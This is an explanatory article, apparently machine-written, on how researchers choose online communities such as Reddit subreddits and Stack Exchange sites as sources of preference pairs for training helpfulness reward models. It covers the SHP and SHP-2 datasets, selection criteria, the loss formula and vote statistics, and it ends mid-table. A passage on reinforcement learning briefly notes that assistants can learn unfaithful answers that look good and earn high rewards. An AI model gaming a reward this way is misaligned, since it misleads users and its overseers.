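# Choosing online communities as sources of helpfulness preference data

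## How do forum votes become training data for judging helpfulness?

A preference pair is one question with two answers, one of them marked as preferred. Researchers use many such pairs to train a preference model (or reward model), a program that scores answers to questions, giving better answers higher scores. Developers of chat assistants use these models to steer an assistant towards answers that people find helpful, because nobody has managed to write a formula for helpfulness. Some pairs come from paid annotators, who read two answers and pick one. Others come from online forums, where users answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. Anyone who uses pairs from forums has to choose which communities to take them from.

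### From a cooking question to a preference pair

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains about 385,000 preference pairs from Reddit. The example in its documentation, last updated in March 2023, comes from r/askculinary, a cooking subreddit. A subreddit is a topic forum on Reddit with its own members, rules and moderators.

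The asker had to take apart ten pounds of raspberries down to the seeds and had been using tweezers. One member suggested Pectinex, an enzyme cooks use to strip citrus segments, and wondered whether a short soak would free the seeds. Another wrote that raspberry stains fade within weeks and hoped that "she" would get nice photos of the ones on her dress. A copy of the documentation on DagsHub, a hosting site for data and code, lists scores of 340 for the enzyme comment and 166 for the stain comment. A score in SHP is a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1, so the stain comment received a net 165 votes even though it didn't help the asker. The score ratio, which is the preferred answer's score divided by the other's, is 2.05.

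Scores alone are not enough to tell which answer readers preferred, because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, since an earlier comment's lead may come from exposure. (Their numbered list of selection rules reverses the order, but according to both their explanation and the data fields, the preferred comment came second.) The enzyme answer meets this rule because it was posted two seconds after the other answer and scored 174 points higher. The rule matters little for this pair, though, because a two-second head start could hardly have produced or hidden a gap that large.

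Each entry in the dataset contains the question, the two answers in random order, and a label for the preferred one. It also includes the scores and posting times for researchers who want to filter the data.

### Voting on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Quora

On Reddit, members post questions, links or remarks in a subreddit, and others comment and vote the comments up or down. The highest-scoring comments appear first by default, according to the introductory guide *What Is Reddit?*, though readers can sort by date or bring up comments with many votes both ways. *Orbiting Around Reddit's Rating System*, a blog post by the software agency Infinum, says members are meant to upvote what contributes to the conversation and downvote what does not or is off-topic. Individual subreddits can set their own rules. Contributing to a conversation is a looser standard than helping the person who asked,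 and the remark about stains may well have contributed.

Stack Exchange is a network of moderated question-and-answer sites, each on one subject. Its site for programmers, Stack Overflow, has a stricter written standard for votes. Users are supposed to upvote posts that are interesting, well-researched and useful, and downvote posts that contain wrong information, show poor research or fail to communicate. They can vote only after earning enough reputation by contributing useful posts. The page shows each post's upvotes minus its downvotes, a count that can fall below zero, and the asker can also accept one answer as the best. Askers and voters sometimes disagree. *Wisdom in the Social Crowd* (Wang, Gill and colleagues, 2013) found that 7% of accepted answers in Stack Overflow's records up to July 2012 had fewer votes than the average answer to the same question.

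Quora covers general subjects and adds a social network in which users follow one another. At the time of that study, it named an answer's upvoters but hid the downvotes, which affected only the order of the answers. A proprietary algorithm set that order. Rughiniș, Rughiniș and colleagues (2014), in *Digital Rhetoric in Collaborative Knowledge-Making*, noted that an answer's visibility depended strongly on upvotes but also on recency and the author's popularity. Upvote counts from those years therefore partly measured how many people the author could reach. Quora may work differently now. Wang, Gill and colleagues found that about 40% of answers on each of the two sites had no votes, so a large share of forum writing carries little or no signal for this purpose.

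Researchers have turned these counts into pairs in several ways. The Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. It then sampled two answers with different scores. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 15 both score 4 and cannot form a pair, so the asker's acceptance counts about as much as doubling the votes. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, randomly sampled two answers with different net votes.

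### The preference model and its loss

A preference model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next piece of text, with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. This number is the reward, r. To get from rewards to preferences, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

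P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the voters' actual choice. Askell and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of the two rewards:

loss = −log P(better preferred to worse) = log(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better)))

Suppose that early in training the model gives the enzyme answer a reward of 1.4 and the stain answer 0.4. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the model gave both answers the same reward, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the two rewards were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31.

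Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair's effect on the reward difference is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the swapped one, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the largest effect. This is desirable if the votes were right, but a pair in which voters rewarded a good joke over a good answer has just as large an effect.

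Two properties of the formula matter when choosing communities. First, the loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so 101.4 and 100.4 would have given the same loss, and a reward does not show that an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, and both may be wrong. Second, the loss does not reflect how many votes each answer received. Unless researchers filter or weight the pairs, a pair with scores of 340 and 166 counts the same as a pair with scores of 3 and 2.

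### What preference models are for

Preference models are mainly used in reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the preference model are harmful because training pushes the assistant towards whatever gets a high reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues mention the familiar case of unfaithful answers that look good on the surface and get high rewards.

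A simpler method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant generates N answers, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This avoids the instability of reinforcement learning but requires generating N answers to each prompt.

Preference models are also used to grade other systems' text. The Stanford team released two models, called SteamSHP, for this purpose and for reinforcement learning. It trained them on SHP and the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of annotators' choices. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, picks the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller, with 780 million, does so in 72.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures measure agreement with the people who voted or annotated, so they are evidence of helpfulness only to the extent that those people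 were rewarding it.

### Forum pairs and annotators' pairs

The most obvious reason to use forums is cost. Lambert estimates that a small contract for annotators' comparisons costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, and expects teams to discard a good part of the early batches. Forum users have already voted without being paid, so Askell and colleagues could prepare 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Wang, Lin and colleagues later drew about 15 million from Stack Exchange. The smaller datasets that researchers use to finish training a preference model typically hold thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

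Forum questions also come from people who wanted an answer, like the person who asked about raspberries, rather than from people hired to write prompts. The answers were written by people too, some of whom have professional knowledge that a general annotator or a language model may lack.

That last advantage has a drawback, because the preference model will have to judge an assistant's answers, which differ in style and typical mistakes from what people write on forums. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons are "on-policy", meaning that annotators compare outputs of the model in training or of its close relatives. Forum pairs never meet that condition. Askell and colleagues kept the better comment in each Reddit pair and replaced the worse one with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters. Preference models first trained on these mixed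 pairs did significantly better than those first trained on the original pairs on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and somewhat better on ranking summaries. Neither kind of pair had a consistent advantage on ethics tests with purely human-written text. The researchers suspect that the gains arose because the first two tests contain machine-written text. If so, the result favours on-policy data, since an assistant's answers are machine-written too.

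The judgements differ as well as the texts. An annotator sees both answers side by side and follows instructions; Askell and colleagues typically asked annotators to pick the more helpful and honest response. A forum voter may have read only one of the two answers, can usually see how others have voted, and has no instructions from a researcher about what to look for. However, a forum pair combines the reactions of dozens or hundreds of people, while a pair in HH-RLHF records one person's choice.

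Many researchers have used forum data to complement smaller, more specific datasets. Askell and colleagues trained on forum pairs first and a more specific dataset second, and found that the forum stage substantially reduced how much of the specific data they needed. The benefit appeared mainly in models above roughly a billion parameters.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Askell and colleagues call an assistant helpful if it clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question as concisely and efficiently as it can, asks for details when it needs them, and redirects ill-informed requests. Harmlessness is a separate requirement that the assistant avoid offensive or discriminatory language, decline to assist in dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and take care with sensitive advice. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful.

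SHP's labels concern only helpfulness, and the Stanford team advise against using the dataset to reduce harm because they did not design it to include the toxic content from which a model could learn to detect toxicity. They left out posts for over-18s, chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry, and required every comment to have a score of at least 2. An abusive comment that members voted down therefore never appears as the rejected answer in a pair. Two competent answers to a harmless question also don't teach a model when to refuse. For harm reduction, the team recommend the part of HH-RLHF whose labels mark the less harmful answer.

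Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *VASTU* that votes don't track harmlessness even indirectly, although people tend to downvote abuse. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% of scores in their own subreddit and half from below the 70th percentile. Then they ranked the comments by how non-toxic an automatic detector rated them. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.45, which is the chance that it placed a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5. Among comments that moderators had left up, those rated less toxic were if anything slightly less popular.

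### A vote means something different in each community

Goyal and colleagues also argue that one community can penalise what another values, and they tested whether a model does better when it learns each subreddit separately. Their strongest model averaged 0.74 when trained on one subreddit at a time and 0.73 when trained on all fifteen together, even though each single-subreddit model learned from at most 4,000 comments and the pooled model from up to 60,000. Local votes must therefore carry a good deal of information that votes from elsewhere do not. The fifteen communities must also have something in common, or the pooled model could hardly have come so close.

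Some of that local information has little to do with helpfulness. Prompted language models of the GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini generation, which had not been trained on the communities, tended to fail to recognise highly rated comments that relied on inside references, casual humour or first-hand experience.

Written rules are a poor guide to what a community's votes reward. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared the language features that earn upvotes in five subreddits with those communities' guidelines, and concluded that the norms behind success remain largely implicit. Most of the rules in r/unpopularopinion and r/pcmasterrace, for instance, are restrictions. Finding the unwritten norms requires reading the comments. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three coders read the comments on 50 posts from five subreddits. They chose posts whose comments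 differed most in score and worked out, for each community, why some comments scored higher than others.

Researchers who train a model on forum votes partly determine what it will treat as helpful when they choose whose votes to count. For example, r/askhistorians expects answers to cite sources, while most comments in SHP cite none. Researchers can only choose the voters, whereas a company that hires annotators can put its idea of helpfulness into their instructions and revise them after the first batch. The Stanford team chose subreddits by considering whether each one was large, had posts that asked questions, had members who valued answers for their helpfulness, and required those answers to rest on something more objective than personal experience.

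## Which communities have researchers chosen, and by what rules?

Researchers chose forum communities as sources of training data before the Stanford team wrote down its four criteria. Their selection rules range from a one-line judgement of quality to numerical thresholds, and several projects had goals other than building a model that judges helpfulness.

### One subreddit in 2019, fifty in 2021

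For *ELI5* (2019), Fan, Jernite and colleagues wanted a model that could write explanations of a paragraph or more. They noted that Yahoo Answers, Quora and many subreddits have open-ended questions, and chose r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit that encourages answers a five-year-old could understand. They chose it mainly because it would make the model's task easier. Answers there should be self-contained, so they rely less on prior knowledge of the world, and simple language is easier to model.

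ELI5 includes only the highest-scoring answer to each of 272,000 questions from r/explainlikeimfive. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also met the minimum score, but the researchers didn't form pairs, so ELI5 is not preference data. In a random sample of 500 questions, they found that 94.5% of the top answers fully addressed the question. This is good evidence that top answers in the subreddit respond to what people asked, but it doesn't show that the top answer was better than the runner-up, which a preference pair would need.

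A later release of ELI5 added r/askscience and r/AskHistorians to the original r/explainlikeimfive. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reproduces the dataset's documentation, which describes all three subreddits as places where users ask factual questions that need long answers. SHP later included all three.

When Askell and colleagues prepared Anthropic's pre-training pairs in 2021, they took Stack Exchange data from its public archive and described no selection of sites. For Reddit, they used a "whitelist" of subreddits that they believed had the highest data quality. Anthropic did not release the pairs, but the paper lists the whitelisted subreddits in an appendix. The list has 51 entries but only 50 subreddits, because r/UpliftingNews appears twice.

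The whitelist includes r/askscience, r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, but also r/mildlyinteresting, where members mostly share photographs, r/Showerthoughts, where they share passing thoughts, and r/WritingPrompts, where they reply with short stories. The team's idea of quality was therefore not limited to helpful answers to questions. The only exclusion the team explains is r/AmItheAsshole, where members judge each other's conduct in disputes. The team left it out because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgements that they used in a later stage of training, which is a sensible precaution but unrelated to the quality of its comments.

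The whitelist also covered only about 13% of the data, the pairs from the chosen subreddits. About 70% came from Stack Exchange. The mixture also included 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where the better text was the page after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

### The four criteria for SHP

The Stanford team were more explicit. Their documentation lists four things they considered when choosing subreddits:

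1. whether the subreddit was well-known, which they define as having at least 100,000 subscribers;
2. whether people would expect a post there to ask a question or give an instruction;
3. whether members valued responses for their helpfulness;
4. whether comments needed "some objectivity" behind them and could not be "entirely about personal experiences".

They give r/askscience as an example that meets the fourth criterion and r/AskAmericans as one that does not. Someone who asks Americans what they eat for breakfast may get honest and useful replies, but other readers cannot check them, and expertise would not make one reply better than another.

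The fourth criterion is mildly worded. It requires only "some" objectivity and rules out comments that are "entirely" about personal experience, so a baker's comment explaining why a cake sank would easily pass even if she added that it had once happened to her. The second criterion is about what people expect of a subreddit, and the team did not apply it to individual posts. Their filters require a post to be text, unedited and written before 2023, among other things, but none requires it to ask a question.

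Good moderation was in effect a fifth criterion, although the team mention it only when they discuss the dataset's biases.

These criteria all apply to whole subreddits, but SHP contains only a selection of each one's posts. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so the team started with the 1,000 highest-scoring of all time. They then used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, up to a total of 7,500 per subreddit. The highest-scoring posts may be unusually entertaining, so a subreddit could meet the third criterion in its ordinary threads but not in its most popular ones.

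### What the 18 subreddits contribute

SHP has 385,563 pairs. The grouping below is by subject, and the counts come from the Stanford documentation.

| Kind of community | Subreddits (pairs) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | askculinary (50,367), askbaking (47,647) | 98,014 | 25% |
| Engineering and cars | askengineers (62,888), askcarguys (3,503) | 66,391 | 17% |
| Academic subjects | askscience (15,192), askphilosophy (11,592), askphysics (8,360), askanthropology (4,381), askhistorians (3,541), asksocialscience (3,041) | 46,107 | 12% |
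| Professional advice | legaladvice (23,287), askhr (9,331), askdocs (7,219), askvet (3,694) | 43,531 | 11% |
| Debate | changemyview (41,646) | 41,646 | 11% |
| University life and careers | askacademia (35,253) | 35,253 | 9% |
| Fictional worlds | asksciencefiction (32,945) | 32,945 | 9% |
| General explanations | explainlikeimfive (21,676) | 21,676 | 6% |

Four subreddits (r/askengineers, r/askculinary, r/askbaking and r/changemyview) supply 202,548 pairs, or 53% of the total. A preference model trained equally on every pair will get a quarter of its training data from cooking questions and less than 1% from r/askhistorians, the subreddit that the Stanford team single out for expecting citations.

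The four criteria don't require these proportions, which probably arise from the number of people who answer a typical post. A post with n usable comments can produce up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 comments give at most 6 pairs and 20 comments give at most 190. Subreddits where many members answer therefore count for more. The team scraped at most 50 comments per post to stop a few busy posts from dominating. That still allows up to 1,225 pairs per post, although the actual number is much lower because the later comment must have the higher score. In r/askhistorians, moderators remove many answers that fall short of its standards, which is a likely reason it contributes so few pairs. If so, the way SHP forms pairs partly works against the third and fourth criteria, because the strictest communities get the least weight.

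Two of the larger subreddits, which together account for 19% of the pairs, meet the criteria only on a generous reading. In r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The Stanford team expanded "CMV" in titles to "Change my view that", which turns each opinion into an instruction. But commenters are trying to persuade, and a persuasive comment isn't always the most accurate one. In r/asksciencefiction, members ask about fictional worlds, and the answers argue from what happens in the books and films. These answers can be checked against those works, though the facts are of a different kind from those in r/askphysics.

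### From 18 communities to 129

*SHP-2* (2023), from Stanford's natural language processing group, extended the dataset to Stack Exchange. It kept the same four criteria, except that Stack Exchange sites needed a following of only 50,000.

*SHP-2* contains 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas (70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites), according to a copy of its introduction on HackMD, a site for sharing notes. The documentation names all 129 communities, but the number of pairs is less certain. Stanford NLP's file list on Hugging Face, a hosting site for models and datasets, gives only a range of 1 to 10 million. An overview of all Stanford NLP datasets listed 3.97 million rows for SHP-2, without explaining the difference. Counting only the training portion would not explain it either, since that portion should hold about 90% of the pairs, or 4.3 million.

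SHP-2 keeps all 18 original subreddits and adds 52. Fifteen of the original 18 have names that begin with "ask", which suggests that people go there with questions. Only three of the additions have such names (asklinguistics, askeconomics and asknetsec). Some of the other additions are clearly advice forums, such as r/techsupport and r/mechanicadvice, but many are about an interest, such as r/crochet, r/espresso and r/fishing. SHP-2 shares ten subreddits with Anthropic's whitelist, whereas SHP shared four.

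### Do the additions still meet the criteria?

The documentation lists the new communities without explaining each choice, so readers have to compare them with the criteria themselves. Three of the subreddits illustrate why this is difficult.

r/hiking has a problem with the second criterion. It is a general forum, where people ask about boots and trail conditions but also post photographs and accounts of their walks. SHP-2 accepts only text posts from Reddit, which excludes posts that merely link to a picture. A written account of a walk can still get in, and the comments under it would mostly be congratulations or memories of the same trail. Pairs made from those comments would teach a model something about what hikers enjoy reading, but very little about helpfulness. How serious this is depends on the share of r/hiking's text posts that ask for something, which researchers could find out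 by reading a sample.

r/moviesuggestions has no trouble with the second criterion, because its members ask for films to watch. The fourth is harder. A request for a heist film without much violence does put some factual limits on the answers, and a violent war film would simply be a bad reply. But once several films fit the request, the votes mostly record how many readers liked each one. r/ifyoulikeblank, where members name something they like and ask for similar things, has the same problem, and "similar" is a looser condition than most requests in r/moviesuggestions contain.

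If r/AskAmericans fails the fourth criterion, r/moviesuggestions and r/ifyoulikeblank should probably fail it too. The Stanford team use r/AskAmericans as their example of a community that does not qualify, even though its replies include facts, such as prices or school holidays. Recommendations usually include some facts about the film as well, so that is not enough to qualify the other two subreddits, even though the criterion excludes only comments that are entirely personal.

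A few of the Stack Exchange sites seem to fail the third criterion, that voters value an answer for its helpfulness, because nobody on them needs help. On the Puzzling site, the person who posts a riddle usually knows the solution already. On the Code Golf site, members compete to solve a programming task in as few characters as possible. Answers on both sites are about as objective as forum answers get, since a solution either works or doesn't. But votes on Code Golf may favour code that would be a poor answer elsewhere, because very short programs tend to be hard to read.

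Because of these cases, a researcher who relies on the four criteria to describe SHP-2 will be wrong about some of its communities, and should check the list itself. The cases don't show that SHP-2 is worse training data than SHP.

### Rules from other projects

Other researchers have handled the same problems by filtering individual answers. *LIMA* (2023) used forum answers in a small set of examples for an assistant to imitate, not to train a preference model. The researchers divided Stack Exchange's 179 sites into 75 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 99 on other subjects, and discarded 5 as too niche. They thought Stack Exchange answers were close enough to those of a helpful assistant to collect automatically. They selected Reddit answers by hand because they found that highly upvoted ones tend to be "humorous or trolling". That finding is about Reddit as a whole,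 and SHP's criteria can be understood as an attempt to find the subreddits where it is least true.

*LIMA* also removed any Stack Exchange answer written in the first person, to match the style of an assistant. This rule overlaps with SHP's fourth criterion, and a program can apply it to each answer. But it is a crude substitute for that criterion, because it would remove an engineer's sound advice that begins with "I would check the bearings first" and keep a personal opinion phrased as a general truth.

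Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024), in *HumanRankEval*, came closest to SHP's concern with objectivity. Their test compares a language model's ranking of answers with the ranking by human votes. Because some Stack Exchange topics are subjective, they tried to select "more objective/quantitative" ones, where they expected most people to agree on which answers are good. Their 14 topics include physics, statistics, LaTeX, Python and the English language, and some topics combine several smaller sites.

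Agreement among readers and a basis in fact are different requirements, although they often go together. Thousands of film fans can agree on a favourite even though the choice is a matter of taste, and trained philosophers can disagree about which of two well-argued answers is better. Agreement is arguably more relevant for preference pairs, since a pair is meant to show which answer people in general prefer. But a model trained only on topics where people agree would learn little about questions on which reasonable people want different answers.

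Gritta and colleagues also balanced their data across topics, which SHP does not do. They took exactly 500 questions per topic so that programming languages would not dominate, and kept the four highest-voted answers to each, for a total of 7,000 questions and 28,000 answers.

The test's rankings of chat models had a correlation of 0.96 with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the replies of two models, compared with 0.92 for MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 grades. This supports the test as a whole, but we can't tell whether the choice of topics was responsible, because the researchers did not build a second version from subjective topics for comparison.

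Some projects have good reason to ignore SHP's criteria. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) chose 680 subreddits for their high activity and diverse norms, and sampled up to 100,000 pairs from each. They wanted to predict what each community would approve of, including communities that reward sarcasm, so a forum where people don't value helpfulness was as useful as r/askscience. Wang and colleagues, who studied how preference models improve with scale, used data from whole forums rather than hand-picked communities.

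| Source | Stated rule for choosing communities | Communities | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2019 | Self-contained answers in simple language | 1 subreddit (3 in a later release) | None; 272,000 questions with their top answers |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021, Stack Exchange | None stated | Whole network | 5.8 million for training |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021, Reddit | Subreddits believed to have the highest data quality | 50 subreddits | 1.1 million for training |
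| Stanford, 2023 (SHP) | At least 100,000 subscribers; questions or instructions; helpfulness; some objectivity | 18 subreddits | 385,563 |
| *LIMA*, 2023 | All Stack Exchange sites except 5 niche ones | 174 sites | None; examples to imitate |
| Stanford NLP, 2023 (SHP-2) | As for SHP, with a threshold of 50,000 on Stack Exchange | 70 subreddits and 59 sites | 4.8 million |
| Gritta and colleagues, 2024 | Objective topics where most people would agree on good answers | 14 topics | None; 28,000 answers ranked by votes |
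| Li and colleagues, 2025 | High activity and diverse norms | 680 subreddits | Up to 100,000 per subreddit |

### Which rules can someone else check?

Very few of the rules in the table would lead two researchers to the same list of communities. SHP's subscriber threshold is the clearest exception, because anyone can look up a community's subscriber count. Gritta and colleagues also set numerical limits, such as at least four answers per question and five votes per answer, but these apply to questions and answers within topics they had already chosen.

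The Stanford team applied SHP's second criterion, that posts ask a question or give an instruction, based on what they expected posts to contain. A researcher could instead sample 200 posts from a subreddit, count those that meet the criterion, and require a minimum share. The team's documentation doesn't specify a minimum share, so it offers no way to decide a mixed case like r/hiking.

The criteria on helpfulness and objectivity rest on the team's judgement. The team doesn't report asking several people to rate the candidate subreddits separately, which would have shown how often informed readers disagree. Apart from r/AskAmericans, the documentation doesn't list the candidates the team rejected, so an outsider can't work out the cutoff. Askell and colleagues' belief about quality and Gritta and colleagues' expectation of agreement also rest on judgement. These judgements may still be right,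 since someone who has spent time in r/askculinary can probably tell that its members care about good cooking advice. But a new team can't extend the list by following the written rules alone, and the growth from SHP to SHP-2 suggests that even much the same team may apply them differently a few months later.

### How later researchers have used the lists

Researchers who download SHP or SHP-2 inherit these choices. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 500,000 pairs drawn at random from SHP-2 to compare training methods. A random sample roughly preserves each community's share of the original data, including the shares of communities that fit the criteria badly.

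*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) makes a further selection from SHP, using only the subreddits askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy, which hold 41% of its pairs. The paper describes them as "diverse yet well-structured" settings for answering questions, a description that is as much a judgement as Anthropic's whitelist was. The researchers scored their results with the smaller SteamSHP model, which was trained on SHP, so the Stanford team's choice of communities influenced both the training data and the scores. Such a test can show whether a method reproduces the preferences in those communities' votes, but not whether those preferences are the right ones.

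*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (September 2026) uses a narrower selection. It takes only the r/explainlikeimfive answers from SHP, the same subreddit that Fan and colleagues chose in 2019. It combines these with answers from Stack Exchange, keeping only sites that mainly use ordinary language and removing posts that are mostly code.

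## How large must a community be, and how many votes make a preference?

SHP includes only subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers. The Stanford team's only stated reason for this number is that they wanted well-known communities. But a preference dataset needs people who vote, several answers to the same question, and enough votes on those answers to show which one readers preferred. A community can have many subscribers and still have too few of all three.

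### Subscribers, voters, answers and pairs

Subscriber counts include many people who never take part. Reddit used to subscribe every new user automatically to a default set of subreddits. In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) studied ten subreddits that joined this set in 2013 and 2014. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, went from 239,805 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. The number of people who comment each month doesn't necessarily grow with subscriptions. r/books had 9.7 million subscribers by October 2016, but its monthly commenters fell by 8.5% in the year after it became a default.

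Reddit no longer shows the member count that SHP's threshold relies on. In September 2025, the company replaced it on each subreddit's page with counts of visitors and contributions (Tubefilter, 2025). Reddit explained that member totals "have never fully reflected true engagement" (quoted in Social Media Today), since people can usually post or comment without joining. Visitor counts are closer to what a researcher needs, although many visitors only read.

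The threshold probably rules out most of Reddit. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the number of active subreddits grew from 3,599 in 2011 to 62,053 in 2020, but the average subreddit had only about 3,100 to 4,100 active users throughout.

Voters are harder to count than subscribers. A comment with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes has a score of 11 in SHP, and so does one with 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. For posts, the dataset also includes the share of votes that were upvotes, u, which makes it possible to work out the total:

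votes = (score − 1) / (2u − 1)

A post with a score of 101 and 75% upvotes must have received 200 votes, 150 up and 50 down. SHP doesn't include the upvote percentage for comments, so nobody can use it to calculate how many people voted on an answer.

The number of answers per question also limits the data. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply, which can't form a pair however many votes it gets. Many replies have no upvotes.

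The number of usable pairs depends on all of this and on how researchers collect the posts. r/askengineers supplies 62,888 pairs to SHP and r/askhistorians 3,541, although both passed the same subscriber threshold. Strict moderation and the time it takes to write a good answer about history may explain part of the difference, but both explanations are guesses. r/explainlikeimfive had 10.4 million subscribers in October 2016, over a hundred times the threshold, but supplies about a third as many pairs as r/askengineers.

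Because of Reddit's search limits, the Stanford team collected at most 7,500 posts from any subreddit. r/askengineers averaged 8.4 pairs per post and r/askhistorians 0.5, assuming the team reached that limit in both. Once a subreddit has enough posts to reach it, further growth can add votes and answers to the posts in SHP but can't increase the number of posts.

### What more voters would add if they voted independently

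More votes are useful because they average out individual mistakes. Suppose that each voter reads two answers, chooses one without knowing what anyone else chose, and has a probability of 0.6 of picking the better one. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Together that makes 0.648, or 65%. For any odd number of voters n, each with probability p of being right, the formula is:

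P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

With p = 0.6, about 40 voters are enough for the majority to be right 90% of the time. The last column matters more for choosing communities. If a forum's members are even slightly more likely to vote for a funnier answer than a more helpful one, a large number of voters makes the wrong label almost certain. A big community is therefore only an advantage if its members tend to reward helpfulness.

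Forum votes also violate the assumptions behind the calculation. Voters tend to follow the score they can see, may read only one of the two answers, and are more likely to read answers near the top of the page. The probability that a voter is right varies by question and may be well below 0.5 when most readers share a misconception.

Correlated votes can be much less informative than independent ones. A standard approximation from survey statistics treats n votes with an average correlation of ρ between them as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. If ρ is 0.1, then 101 votes are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and the majority is right roughly 73% of the time instead of 98%. For any positive ρ, the result approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so even a million votes with a ρ of 0.1 would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and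 the real correlation surely differs between communities.

### Minimum scores and the cap on comments

SHP leaves out posts with a score below 10 and comments with a score below 2. Since Reddit scores in the dataset start at 1, a post needs at least nine more upvotes than downvotes, and a comment needs at least one more. The weakest pair SHP allows has scores of 3 and 2, a difference of one vote.

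A fixed minimum score favours busy communities. As the Stanford team note, subreddits with more traffic have more high-scoring posts, so a score of 10 may be ordinary in r/explainlikeimfive and exceptional in a small forum. A small community could therefore lose most of its posts to the minimum, which is probably the best practical argument for a subscriber threshold.

SHP-2 has looser rules for Stack Exchange. A question there needs a score of only 5, and an answer can have any nonzero score, including a negative one. SHP-2 accepts lower scores because Stack Exchange has stricter moderation than Reddit, and because a negative score there is expected to indicate a wrong answer more often than an abusive one, which makes it useful for training. As a result, a pair can consist of two answers that voters disliked, such as one at −1 and one at −4, with the first marked as preferred.

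Score ratios are not comparable between Stack Exchange and Reddit, because scores start at 0 on Stack Exchange and at 1 on Reddit. If one answer has two net upvotes and another has one, the ratio is 2/1 = 2 on Stack Exchange but 3/2 = 1.5 on Reddit. A filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 would keep the Stack Exchange pair and discard the Reddit one. Ratios are also misleading when scores are negative, since −1 divided by −4 is 0.25 even though −1 is the higher score.

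Even with the cap of 50 comments per Reddit post, a single post could produce up to 1,225 pairs, a third as many as r/askhistorians has in total. Those pairs would contain much less information than 1,225 independent pairs would, because they would all come from the same 50 scores, with each comment appearing in 49 pairs.

The Stanford team warn that this repetition makes it easy for a model to overfit, which means learning the particular comments in the training data so closely that it does worse on new ones. They suggest training for fewer passes through the data and limiting the number of pairs from each post. SHP-2 doesn't limit the number of pairs from each Stack Exchange question, as these questions have fewer answers.

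### Should researchers drop pairs with close scores?

The Stanford team recommend considering a minimum score ratio for training pairs. They trained a model on r/askculinary using only pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and it was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, with "no real downsides" above that. However, they also limited this training set to 5 pairs per post, and they don't report a run that changes only one of the two, so some or all of the improvement may have come from that limit.

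Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in WorldPM, using Stack Exchange. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote, grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their scores, and compared the groups as training data. The table gives the results on five benchmarks. Higher numbers mean the model picked the right answer more often.

| Benchmark | Gap of 1–2 | Gap of 3–5 | Gap of 6–10 | Gap of 11 or more |
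|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
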